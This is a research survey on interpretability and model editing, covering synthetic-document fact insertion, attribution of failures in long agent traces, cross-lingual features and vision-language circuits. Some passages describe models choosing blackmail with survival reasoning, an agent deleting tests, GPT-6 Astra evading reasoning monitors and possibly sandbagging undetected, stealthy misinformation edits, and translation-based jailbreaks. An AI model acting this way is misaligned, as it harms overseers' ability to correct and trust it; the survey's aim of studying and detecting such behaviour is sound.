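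Training on synthetic documents relies less on knowing the model's internals. A language model writes many texts, such as travel guides, news reports and histories of Italian engineering, set in a world where the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The researcher fine-tunes the target model on these texts. They can state many of the consequences, so the target model doesn't have to derive them all from one changed entry.

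In 2025 Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models accept facts inserted in different ways. They asked questions several logical steps away from the fact and challenged the models to reconsider. Training on synthetic documents often produced beliefs that behaved like ordinary knowledge, while prompting and direct editing didn't. The main exception was facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world, which remained fragile and may include the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

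The simplest option is to put the fact in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues began each question with "Imagine that" and the new fact. This beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on a model with 20 billion parameters. When LLaMA failed with this method, it usually avoided answering instead of giving a wrong answer. MeLLo, a method from Zhong and colleagues, keeps edits in an external memory, splits a question into steps, and checks each provisional answer against the stored edits. It beat the weight-editing methods on MQuAKE by a large margin.

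Supplying the fact in the prompt is probably the best choice for a company that wants its assistant to know about a new prime minister, because it costs little and is easy to reverse. It is a poor choice for removing dangerous knowledge, because the weights don't change and anyone who controls the prompt can leave the instruction out. Training on synthetic documents does change the weights, but it takes more computing than a single edit and may affect other behaviour. None of these comparisons used the same models and questions for every method, so they don't support an exact ranking.

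### The path to 2030

Better editing will probably continue to reduce side effects, but updating a fact's consequences along with the fact needs a different way of updating models. An editor that changes one association has no information about what follows from it. A language model could list the consequences, and a batch editor could insert them all. But the list will miss some, and if each fact has 25 consequences, a batch of 10,000 edits covers fewer than 400 facts. Training the model on documents and having it look facts up when needed both let it infer more of the consequences itself.

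The milestone should be an update of 1,000 real facts, made in sequence to a frontier-size model, that an independent group tests without putting the facts in the prompt. The model would have to:

- answer 90% of direct and paraphrased questions in its own words
- answer two- and three-step questions about the new facts at least 90% as often as comparable questions about old ones
- change its answers to fewer than 2% of neighbouring facts
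- lose no more than one percentage point on tests of general ability.

The group would count failed edits as failures instead of leaving them out. It would also repeat some questions in other languages, since an edit made in one language often doesn't change the model's answers in another.

Developers will probably reach this by 2030 by training on documents, perhaps with some protection for existing knowledge. Local edits to a few matrices probably won't be enough, because they have done so badly on multi-step questions. These predictions and the thresholds are inferences from the results above, and none of the researchers cited here has published a forecast for them.

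Reaching the milestone through training would solve a practical problem without showing that anyone understands how the model stores facts. It could also make tampering harder to detect. Barez and colleagues warn that precise editing could let an attacker insert misinformation unnoticed. At present an auditor might catch such an edit because the model's related answers contradict it, but if the edit's consequences followed, many of those contradictions would disappear.

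## Explaining what an agent did over a long run

Most of the tests so far cover a model's answer to one short prompt. An agent may work on a task for hours, and a mistake in its second step may do no visible damage until its three-hundredth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds each prompt, calls tools such as a web browser, and keeps track of the task. The agent trace is the full record of the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. After a failure, an investigator wants to know which part of the trace caused it and what happened inside the model at that point.

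### Why methods for one token fail

Suppose an agent takes 500 steps and each step adds 4,000 tokens, for a total of 2 million. Most of these tokens would be web pages, files and program output. If the model wrote a tenth of them, explaining everything it wrote would take 200,000 attribution graphs, one per token. At an optimistic ten minutes per graph, one person would need about 17 years of full-time work to read them.

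Storing the activations is manageable. The residual stream at all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take up about 524 gigabytes. Attention is harder to analyse, because 2 million positions form about 2 trillion pairs for every head. In practice, the harness often summarises or drops old text, which reduces the number of pairs but can lose information. Real investigations can be even larger. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents in one OpenAI evaluation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

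More computing power wouldn't help trace causes that pass outside the network. A coding agent might write a note at step 40 calling a folder of tests obsolete, then read the note at step 310 and delete the folder. An attribution graph can trace the deletion back to the words of the note, but no further, because the agent read them from a file. To find out why the agent wrote the note, an investigator has to start a new trace at step 40.

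Even a single step of a real agent can defeat circuit methods. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites, with up to ten interactions per task and a list of the available actions at each step. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, the model would try to type into a search box on a page that had none. Three common assumptions broke down:

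- A few components should be responsible. The best combination of changes to attention heads and MLPs fixed only 8.9% of the invented actions, and it spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones.
- The same part of the input should matter each time. Corrupting the action list had little effect when the agent had already used the same page element, because it could recover the element from its history. This was the case in half of the valid steps.
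- The investigator should be able to build a matched pair of prompts for patching. Removing the valid action that the agent had chosen made it invent one in only 38% of cases, and the two runs diverged after a single step.

### A procedure that narrows the search

It is more practical to treat the run as an experiment that can be repeated, and to look inside the model only where the outcome changes. For the deleted tests, this could work as follows:

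1. Save everything needed to restart the run from any step, including the messages, tool results, files, model version and sampling settings.
2. Rerun the whole task, say 100 times. If the agent deletes the tests in 90 runs, the cause is probably in the task or the model's general tendencies. If it does so in two, something unusual happened in this run.
3. Restart the original run from 20 evenly spaced steps, 30 times each, and find the stretch in which deletion becomes likely.
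4. Within that stretch, replace or remove single steps, sentences or tool results, and rerun from there.
5. Read the activations at the decisive places, and look for a representation that separates the runs that end in deletion from the rest.
6. Change that representation and rerun, using a random change of the same size as a control.
7. Test the explanation on new runs with different files and wording.

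Step 3 takes 600 partial reruns, which use about as much computing as 300 full runs. Thirty reruns give a margin of error of up to about 18 percentage points, so they can only reveal large shifts. No study cited here carries out the whole procedure on a long run, but several have tested parts of it.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to tool results. The researchers remove one of the ten documents that the agent would have seen in a search, then replay the run from that step with everything earlier unchanged. Repeating this for every document in every search shows how each document affects the rest of the run, not just the next answer.

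### Finding the step that caused the failure

Asking another language model to read the trace takes far less computing, but it is inaccurate. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best such judges identify the step responsible for the failure only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of agent failures. A judge can easily blame the step that carried out a harmful action when the agent had decided on that action in an earlier step.

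Shah's method makes the model choose again at one step and then runs the agent forward many times. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) illustrates a complication with this method using an artificial run of four steps. Steps 1, 2 and 3 are coin flips, each 0 or 1. Step 4 copies step 2 with 90% probability and otherwise reverses it. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4, so steps 1 and 3 have no influence. In the recorded run, the values were 0, 1, 1, 1, so the outcome was 1.

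| Redrawn step | Real influence on the outcome | Change when later steps are also redrawn | Change when later steps reuse their random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Direct, and through step 4 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | Direct | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Step 1 looks as important as step 2 because rerunning from step 1 also flips the coin at step 2 again. To correct for this, Shah picks the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome, which he calls the point of commitment. Mahale instead reuses the random numbers from the later steps of the original run, which gives steps 1 and 3 an effect of exactly zero.

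An effect of zero still doesn't prove that a step was harmless. In the one run in ten where step 4 reverses step 2, any change to step 2 raises one half of the outcome and lowers the other, so the two changes cancel. A step also shows no effect if the model always makes the same choice there, because choosing again changes nothing. With a real language model, reusing random numbers works less well once the text of the two runs differs.

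In 60 draws of this artificial run, Shah's rule picked step 4 every time, while Mahale's method gave step 2 the largest effect in 52. Both answers are right, because step 4 is where the outcome became fixed and step 2 is the choice that made most of the difference. Investigators should say which of these they mean by "cause" in a report.

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. If an agent leaks a file only because it both opened the wrong folder and skipped a permission check, correcting either mistake would have prevented the leak, so testing them separately assigns full blame to each. To divide the blame, Shah also calculates Shapley values, which average a step's effect over many combinations of the other steps. In an artificial case where two steps were equally responsible, the steps were assigned values of 0.44 and 0.45, out of a total effect of 0.91.

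Both researchers validated their methods on artificial runs, and Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools. Real tools can send emails or change databases, so an investigator needs a copy of the environment that can be reset. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes related systems, including one that replaces a step with a workable alternative and checks whether the task then succeeds. This helps with repairs, but a change can make a run succeed without correcting the original cause of the failure.

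Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, using 1,351 traces from agents doing jobs such as banking and software development. Each trace is labelled with the main cause of one action. They tested two simple methods that don't rerun the agent. One adds the parts of the trace in order and measures how much more likely each part makes the action. It ranked the labelled cause first in 37% of cases. The other removes each part in turn, and it ranked the labelled cause first in 54%.

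Removal found the cause of an unsafe action 85% of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but 37% of the time when it was further back. The longest trace had only 97 parts, and the cause was on average two to four parts before the action, so a 500-step run would probably be harder. The labels are also uncertain, because language models helped to write them and some traces have more than one plausible explanation.

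### Thought anchors

Once the search has narrowed to a few steps, the investigator can test individual sentences in the model's reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that have an unusually large influence on what follows. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten maths problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

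They restarted the model 100 times at each sentence and compared the final answers. A restart often produces the same idea in other words, so they counted only those in which the new sentence had a different meaning. The importance of sentence S is

importance(S) = D_KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with S)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as their distributions become more different. If the model is right 50% of the time with a different sentence in place of S and 90% of the time with S, the importance is about 0.51.

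Sentences that stated a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than calculations. A simpler test, interrupting the model and forcing it to answer, had ranked calculations highest. The difference makes sense because once the model has chosen a plan, it usually does the calculation anyway.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first estimated 20, counting four binary digits for each 6, but the answer is 19 because the leading zero doesn't count. Its expected accuracy fell steadily until sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. Interrupting the model at sentence 13 would have missed the rise because it couldn't yet give the right answer.

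Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences, often those that stated plans or doubts. In another test, they blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how later sentences changed. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling, with rank correlations of about 0.2, so blocking attention can't replace the reruns.

Resampling every sentence could take about 30 million tokens for one of these short traces. For the 500-step agent, it would take about 685,000 reruns, totaling some 170 million agent steps, most with tool calls, and nearly 70 billion tokens of model output. Sentence-level analysis is therefore feasible only after a coarser search.

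The method has worked on other short tasks. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) uses it on puzzles whose premises contradict common knowledge. At first, the models' reasoning depended mostly on recalling facts and expressing doubt. When the models were prompted to acknowledge the strange premises first, their reasoning depended more on planning and calculation, and accuracy rose.

One weakness is that a model may return to an idea after the researcher has removed it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea did not reappear anywhere in the trace. They studied four open models in a fictional scenario where a model can resort to blackmail. For each model, they used 20 traces that ended in blackmail.

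Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove and had an importance of 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, that is like moving the probability of one from 50% to between 52% and 54%. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival was mostly justification after the fact. But they removed only the sentences, not any motive represented in the activations, so the motive could still have been present without being stated.

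They also found that the replacement sentence should come from the model. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern usually had little effect on the outcome. When they resampled until the model produced a sentence with the same meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped entirely. A researcher who used only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the written reasoning had little influence.

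### What the written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning can influence an answer without giving the full reason for it. Macar and colleagues showed this with 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a model more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took one reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied its beginning into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish.

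The more sentences the researchers copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces where the model had a hint. When a bias is spread over hundreds of sentences, there may be no single decisive step for a search to find. The researchers chose questions on which the hint worked, so the result doesn't show how often models fail to mention such influences.

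For safety, it also matters whether someone reading the reasoning can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI calls this monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

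OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and reported that it violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The fall in monitorability therefore isn't evidence that Astra behaves worse, but it makes good test results less reassuring because, when pushed, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the model's reasoning.

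### Reading activations during a run

Activations can provide a warning that a model will invent an action before it writes anything. Aghzal and colleagues applied a linear probe to activations at the end of the prompt. When they compared a case that led to an invented action with one that led to a valid action, the probe scored the invented one higher 80% of the time. Steering along a similar probe's direction as the model began to specify a page element corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

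If those rates held for the whole dataset, steering would reduce the share of invented actions from 32.6% to about 10%. For a better agent that invents only 2% of its actions, the same rates would raise the share to about 7%, because nearly all of its actions are valid and steering would turn some of them into invented ones. Steering also became much less effective when the researchers changed the format of the action list. Even when steering worked, it didn't explain why the model had invented the action.

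SAE features were less useful on the same websites. The features that best separated invented actions from valid ones mostly promoted unrelated words. The SAE had been trained on ordinary text, so it may have had no features for concepts such as keeping to a plan. This is a single result from one pretrained SAE, and SAEs trained on agent traces might do better.

Other researchers have concentrated on the decision to use a tool:

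- *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses probes on SAE features to predict whether the next step needs a tool and whether the call carries a low, medium or high risk.
- *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) identifies SAE features linked to the decision and changes them to test a proposed reason why agents call tools too often.
- *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) combines circuit analysis with transcoders to trace how the request and the tool descriptions contribute to the call.

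These studies show that familiar methods can be applied to agents, but each explains one decision at a time. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) comes closer to following a run, using a probe that detects whether the result of one tool call supplies an input to a later call. Patching activations changed what a later probe detected but not which tool the agent chose, so it is unclear whether the agent uses this information in making that choice.

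Summaries may be a better guide to where to look. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both SAE features and model-written summaries to study agents learning the negotiation game Diplomacy. The summaries reveal changes in strategy that are hard to detect from activations alone.

Running a probe at every step takes very little computation, but false alarms add up. If a probe wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it would flag about 39% of harmless 500-step runs at least once. A developer could require several warnings before stopping a run, but might then miss a harmful action that takes only one step.

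### The path to 2030

Aghzal and colleagues point out that no interpretability benchmark exists for agents. Chen and colleagues label the parts of a trace that caused an action, but not the computation inside the model. A benchmark for the full problem would need environments that researchers can reset, long runs whose causes are known, and a rule for judging explanations of the model's internals. Researchers could create runs with known causes by planting a false note, altering a tool result, or training a specific fault into the model.

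Better records would help too. Mahale argues that logs should include the randomness used in the run. Without it, an investigator can't tell a harmless step from one whose effects happened to cancel out. Developers also need to save the files and tool states to be able to restart a run from the middle. The EU has postponed its logging requirements for many high-risk AI systems to December 2027.

Changes in model design could make the problem harder. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before writing each token. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. If that happened, sentence-level methods would have less written reasoning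 to analyze, and reading activations would become more important.

A convincing demonstration by 2030 would use 100 failed runs of a frontier-size agent, each at least 500 steps long, with causes known only to the organisers. An independent group would have to locate the cause to within five steps in 80 of the runs, including causes that passed through files or tools. In at least 60 runs, the group would also have to identify an internal representation that carried the cause and correctly predict how changing that representation would affect the outcome. Investigators who had only the written trace should do clearly worse.

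These thresholds and odds are the author's inference, because none of the sources above gives a forecast. Locating the cause looks achievable by 2030 for agents in resettable environments, since it depends mainly on good records and enough computing for reruns. Explaining the internal computation in 60 of the runs looks unlikely. In the one detailed study of a real agent failure, researchers could predict and often prevent the mistake, but they couldn't explain how the model made it, even within a single step.

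## Explanations that hold across languages

Researchers build and test most interpretability tools on English text, so a feature label or monitor that works in English may fail in Khmer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes research on reasoning inside models as almost exclusively focused on English. This gap matters for safety because people who want to misuse a model can choose their language. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4 complied with harmful prompts more often after they were translated into low-resource languages, which have little training text.

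### Testing an explanation in another language

Suppose a researcher has explained how a model answers a question in English and wants to know whether the explanation also holds in French. The test has five steps:

1. Write the same prompt in both languages, have native speakers check it, and confirm that the model answers correctly in each. Otherwise a missing feature may only reflect a missing ability.
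2. Record the active features at each layer.
3. At each layer, divide the number of features active in both languages by the number active in either. Compare this with the overlap for unrelated texts in the same two languages.
4. Replace a concept's features in the French run with another concept's features from an English run. Do the same with features that indicate the language.
5. Check whether the answer has the intended meaning and is in the intended language.

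The overlap shows whether the two languages have features in common, and the swaps test whether those features can control the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the study that traced the rhyming couplet, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and for the antonym relation led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only ten appeared in all three pruned attribution graphs, so the features with the most influence on the answer varied more between languages.

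They then changed one part of the computation at a time:

- Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt produced a synonym in the language of the original prompt.
- Replacing "small" with "hot" produced an antonym of "hot", again in the right language.
- Replacing the early features that detect the language changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

The synonym swap began to work only at about four times the features' normal strength, so it is better evidence that the features can control the model's output than of what the model ordinarily does. The antonym features also acted partly by changing where attention heads attended, a step the graphs did not include.

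Lindsey and colleagues found that, on longer texts, features overlapped across languages most in the middle layers and much less near the input and output. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the increase was especially large between Chinese and the two European languages. Claude wrote the translations, which may have made them more alike than texts by native writers. In its summary of the work, Anthropic claims only "a degree of conceptual universality".

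### Shared concepts, an English pivot or separate circuits

There are three main accounts of how a model handles several languages. It might have a shared concept space, where "small" and "petit" activate the same features. It might work in English internally, translating a French question into English and the answer back into French. Or it might have a separate circuit for each language.

| | Shared concept space | English pivot | Separate circuits |
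|---|---|---|---|
| French–Chinese overlap in the middle layers | High | High | Low |
| Putting a concept from an English run into a French run | Works | Works | Fails |
| Middle layers translated into words | No fixed language | English | The prompt's language |
| Model trained without English | Still has a shared space | Can't pivot through English | Still has separate circuits |

The "opposite of small" experiment is therefore good evidence against fully separate circuits for each language, but its concept swaps can't show whether the model uses a concept space shared across languages or converts other languages to English internally.

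The best-known evidence for the pivot comes from the logit lens. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues had Llama 2 translate words between two non-English languages. The intermediate layers often decoded to the English word, as *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) explains. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites this result as evidence that models reason in English, while Lindsey and colleagues take it to mean that representations are multilingual but closest to English.

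Some of the English words that the lens shows may come from the lens itself. In Haiku, the shared features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to English output words than to French or Chinese ones. A lens could therefore show those features as English words even if they represented the concept equally well in every language. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) re-examines the evidence for a hidden English stage, using copying and fill-in-the-blank prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Chinese, Russian, English and French.

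Concept patching tests whether languages share concepts without translating the middle layers into words. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes averaging the activations for "mill" from prompts that translate it between several pairs of languages, then inserting the average while the model translates "skirt" into French. If the model writes the French word for "mill", the languages share a representation of the concept that doesn't determine the output language. The paper reports that shared concept spaces arise early in pretraining. However, the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models began with language-specific representations and gradually merged them.

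Language models must have some language-specific machinery, if only because grammars differ. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models use the same circuits for grammatical processes that English and Chinese share, and different circuits where the two languages differ. The survey also reports that disturbing fewer than 1% of neurons, mostly in early and late layers, can substantially change which language a model writes. This is consistent with language-specific input and output stages around a shared middle.

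### Changing the training languages

The most direct test of whether a shared space depends on English is to train models on different language mixes. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the larger models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders on the models and scored how evenly each feature was active across the languages:

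multilingual score = −(sum over languages of p log p) / log 5

Here p is a language's share of the text sequences that activate the feature. A feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, and one active in a single language scores 0. A feature with 80% of its activity in English and 5% in each of the other four languages scores about 0.48.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was highest in the middle layers for every mix. Llama 3.2 1B and a model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, had the same pattern. The four-layer models did not.

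This is strong evidence that a shared space can form without English, at least in small models. The score doesn't prove that a feature has the same meaning in each language, since a feature for the end of a sentence could also score close to 1. The model without English had no dominant language, so it doesn't show whether Chinese would become the default in a model trained mostly on Chinese. In the other models, features of non-English languages overlapped more with English features as the share of English rose.

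Harrasse and colleagues also replaced the late-layer features for one language with those for another. The model became much more likely to produce the right word in the new language, though making it the top prediction usually took further changes.

### English before content

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, examined when a model settles the language and the content of its answer. They studied Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the activation from a different sentence.

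In Gemma, copying an activation from a prompt that asked for English switched most outputs to English from about layer 16, and an activation from a different sentence worked just as well. Content began to transfer at layer 17, and only from the matching sentence. On multiple-choice reading questions, accuracy with the matching activation rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while the control stayed near chance. Attempts to switch the output between closely related languages had little effect at any layer, and that small effect began around layer 24.

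The order was the same in the other two models, with the stages at layers 18, 19 and 28 in Qwen and 13, 14 and 24 in Llama. Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default. The signal works even when it comes from another sentence, so it can't be an English translation of the sentence being processed, and it isn't evidence that the model literally translates everything into English. But Qian and Scherrer changed only the last token's activation, so an English version of the content could exist at other positions.

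The combined evidence fits a shared concept space in which English is the easiest language for the model to produce. The survey still treats an English-like workspace as a hypothesis about particular models, and few of these experiments included low-resource languages.

### Labels that miss the same meaning

Tokenisation can make features harder to match across languages. In Harrasse and colleagues' models, the tokeniser often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though it was trained on equal amounts of all five languages. Layers up to the third then had to reassemble the words, so an early English feature may have no Arabic counterpart until several layers later.

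*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested SAE features in Gemma 3 27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert text between them without changing the words, so researchers can test the effect of script alone.

English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average feature overlap of 39%, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Between the two Serbian scripts, the overlap was 73%. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) had found much less overlap when it converted languages into Latin letters, but models rarely encounter such text, which may partly explain the lower overlap.

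Karne then selected features that were active on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase and had labels describing a meaning, such as "political leaders". These are the percentages of cases in which the features failed to activate on other versions of the same sentence:

| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Russian translation | 16.6 | 15.4 |
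| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8 | 25.6 |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3 | 34.6 |

The selection favoured English and Russian, so the table probably overstates how much worse the features are in Serbian. This bias doesn't explain the difference between the Serbian scripts. Another feature may sometimes have represented the same meaning, but someone relying on the label would still have missed it.

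Rarity is a plausible cause. Karne cites web-crawl figures in which at least 40% of pages are in English and about 0.2% are in Serbian. Suppose an SAE is trained on 4 billion tokens in those proportions, and a concept occurs once in every 50,000 tokens. The concept would appear over 30,000 times in English but only about 160 times in Serbian, perhaps 50 of those in Cyrillic.

### Probes, steering and edits

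*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* tests an English-trained probe for harmful requests in nine other languages. It reports AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, the probe's AUROC fell from its English level by less than 0.04 in high-resource languages but by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource ones. A drop of 0.42 would leave even a probe that was perfect in English at 0.58, barely better than guessing.

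In an earlier, more encouraging study of 23 languages, a harmfulness direction from high-resource languages worked almost as well on low-resource prompts as in English, even though the models' refusal rate fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. Much of the difference in results is probably due to the harmless examples. Earlier cross-lingual tests used ordinary instructions, which are easier to classify than near misses such as a question about killing a computer process. The performance of detectors of made-up answers has dropped less in low-resource languages than the models' accuracy has, so the loss isn't inevitable for every property.

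Steering with SAE features can also fail. When Qian and Scherrer patched full activations in Gemma, most patches produced English in 76–97% of outputs. When they changed selected SAE features instead, the share stayed at its original 0–5%. The SAEs reconstructed these activations well, so poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain the failure. They could not run the test on Llama because reconstruction was too poor. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English make steering brittle because they represent features of other languages weakly or not at all.

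Changing a model's output language doesn't necessarily improve its answers. The survey cites a study in which changing language-specific neurons did not reliably improve performance on inference and question-answering tests in low-resource languages.

One possible reason ROME edits fail to carry over between languages is that they depend on overlapping keys. If the key for the German "Eiffelturm" had an overlap of 0.4 with the English key (an invented figure), a German question would receive only 40% of the edit. The model could then still answer "Paris" in German while answering "Rome" in English. Training on documents in several languages would depend less on this overlap.

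### The path to 2030

Researchers can start by training dictionaries on more balanced text, as Harrasse and colleagues did. If 20 languages shared the 4 billion tokens equally, the concept in the Serbian example would occur about 4,000 times in each. English would then have far fewer examples, so maintaining the dictionary's quality in English would probably require more tokens, a larger dictionary, or both.

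Labels need broader evidence as well. Karne suggests writing them from examples in several languages and flagging features that behave inconsistently on translations, but hasn't tested these fixes. Native speakers should check the test sentences. In Karne's study, they accepted 96% of machine-written English paraphrases without changes but only 71% of the Serbian ones, although most corrections were small.

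Collections of parallel text already provide much of the material for a benchmark. Belebele, the reading test that Qian and Scherrer used, covers 122 language variants. Native speakers would still need to write near misses, especially for safety monitors. When a monitor trained on English fails in another language, researchers could train a new probe on examples in that language. If the new probe works, the information is present and the original monitor failed to detect it. If the new probe also fails despite enough examples, the model may not represent the distinction clearly, and a better dictionary may not help.

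The gap would count as closed if an independent group tested 100 labelled features and five safety monitors, all fixed in advance, on a frontier-size model in 20 languages. At least half would have to be low-resource languages. In every language:

- features would miss their labelled meaning no more than 1.5 times as often as in English
- monitors would lose no more than 0.05 AUROC on near misses
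- concept swaps would work at least 90% as often as in English, on questions the model could answer in both languages.

No source cited here forecasts this, so the thresholds and odds are the author's inference. Monitors for high-resource languages will probably meet the requirements that apply to them by 2030, since the English-trained probe already comes within 0.04. Meeting all three conditions in ten low-resource languages looks unlikely without better models as well as better tools. In Qian and Scherrer's tests, for example, the language check classed 91.8% of Gemma's English-to-Kashmiri translations as Hindi before the researchers changed anything.

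## Images, speech, robot actions and other architectures

Most interpretability methods rely on words at some step, to label a feature, choose a position to patch, or write a second prompt that differs in one respect. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower can lead a model to the same answer as the words "Eiffel Tower", but the input contains no words. Most methods also assume a standard transformer in which every token passes through the same weights, and many newer models don't work that way.

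### How an image enters a language model

A vision-language model usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, an adapter converts them to the language model's width, and the language model processes them alongside the text. Gemma 3 4B resizes every image to 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. It encodes the patches and pools them into 256 vectors, one for each area of 56 × 56 pixels. Each vector occupies one position in the residual stream, as a text token would.

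This causes three problems for methods designed for text:

- Patches have no words. A researcher can read the tokens that activate a text feature, but an image position only points to a small square of pixels, and the encoder has already mixed in information from the rest of the image.
- One object covers many positions. If the Eiffel Tower fills a quarter of the photo, it takes up about 64 of the 256 positions, so patching one of them may do almost nothing.
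- A clean counterfactual is hard to make. Changing "France" to "Italy" alters one word. Replacing a photo of the Eiffel Tower with one of the Colosseum also changes the sky, the light and the camera angle.

### Labelling features in images

Researchers labelled the neurons of InceptionV1 by looking at the images that activated them. To label thousands of SAE features, they need a language model, and many language models accept only text. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the vectors for individual image patches. To provide text, they divided each image into a grid and had a captioning model describe every cell. A language model could then label a feature from the captions, as it would for a text feature, and use the label to predict the feature's activation in each cell of ten other images, half of them chosen at random.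 The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

A user study supported the score. But Chiaburu and colleagues found that the usual measures, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, did not correlate with the score or with one another. Which of two image SAEs looks better could therefore depend on the measure used.

One of those measures comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025), which reported that SAEs made the units of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, much more monosemantic. Their benchmark also came from a user study, so two measures can disagree even when people approve of both. The captions may explain some of the disagreement, because a caption that reads only "a bird" can't help a language model recognise a feature for the curve of a beak.

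### Tracing an image to an answer

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended attribution graphs to Gemma 3 4B. They trained a transcoder for each of the model's 34 layers, with about 164,000 features per layer. Features that combined an object's appearance with its meaning emerged only from around layer 20. In one test, they gave the model a picture of Mars, suppressed its features for Mars and activated features they had found using a picture of Earth. The later features and the model's answer changed to Earth.

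They also traced a common mistake, in which the model counts five fingers on a hand that has six. The graph suggests that the encoder's strong signal for "hand" activates features for "five" and outweighs the features that count the fingers shown.

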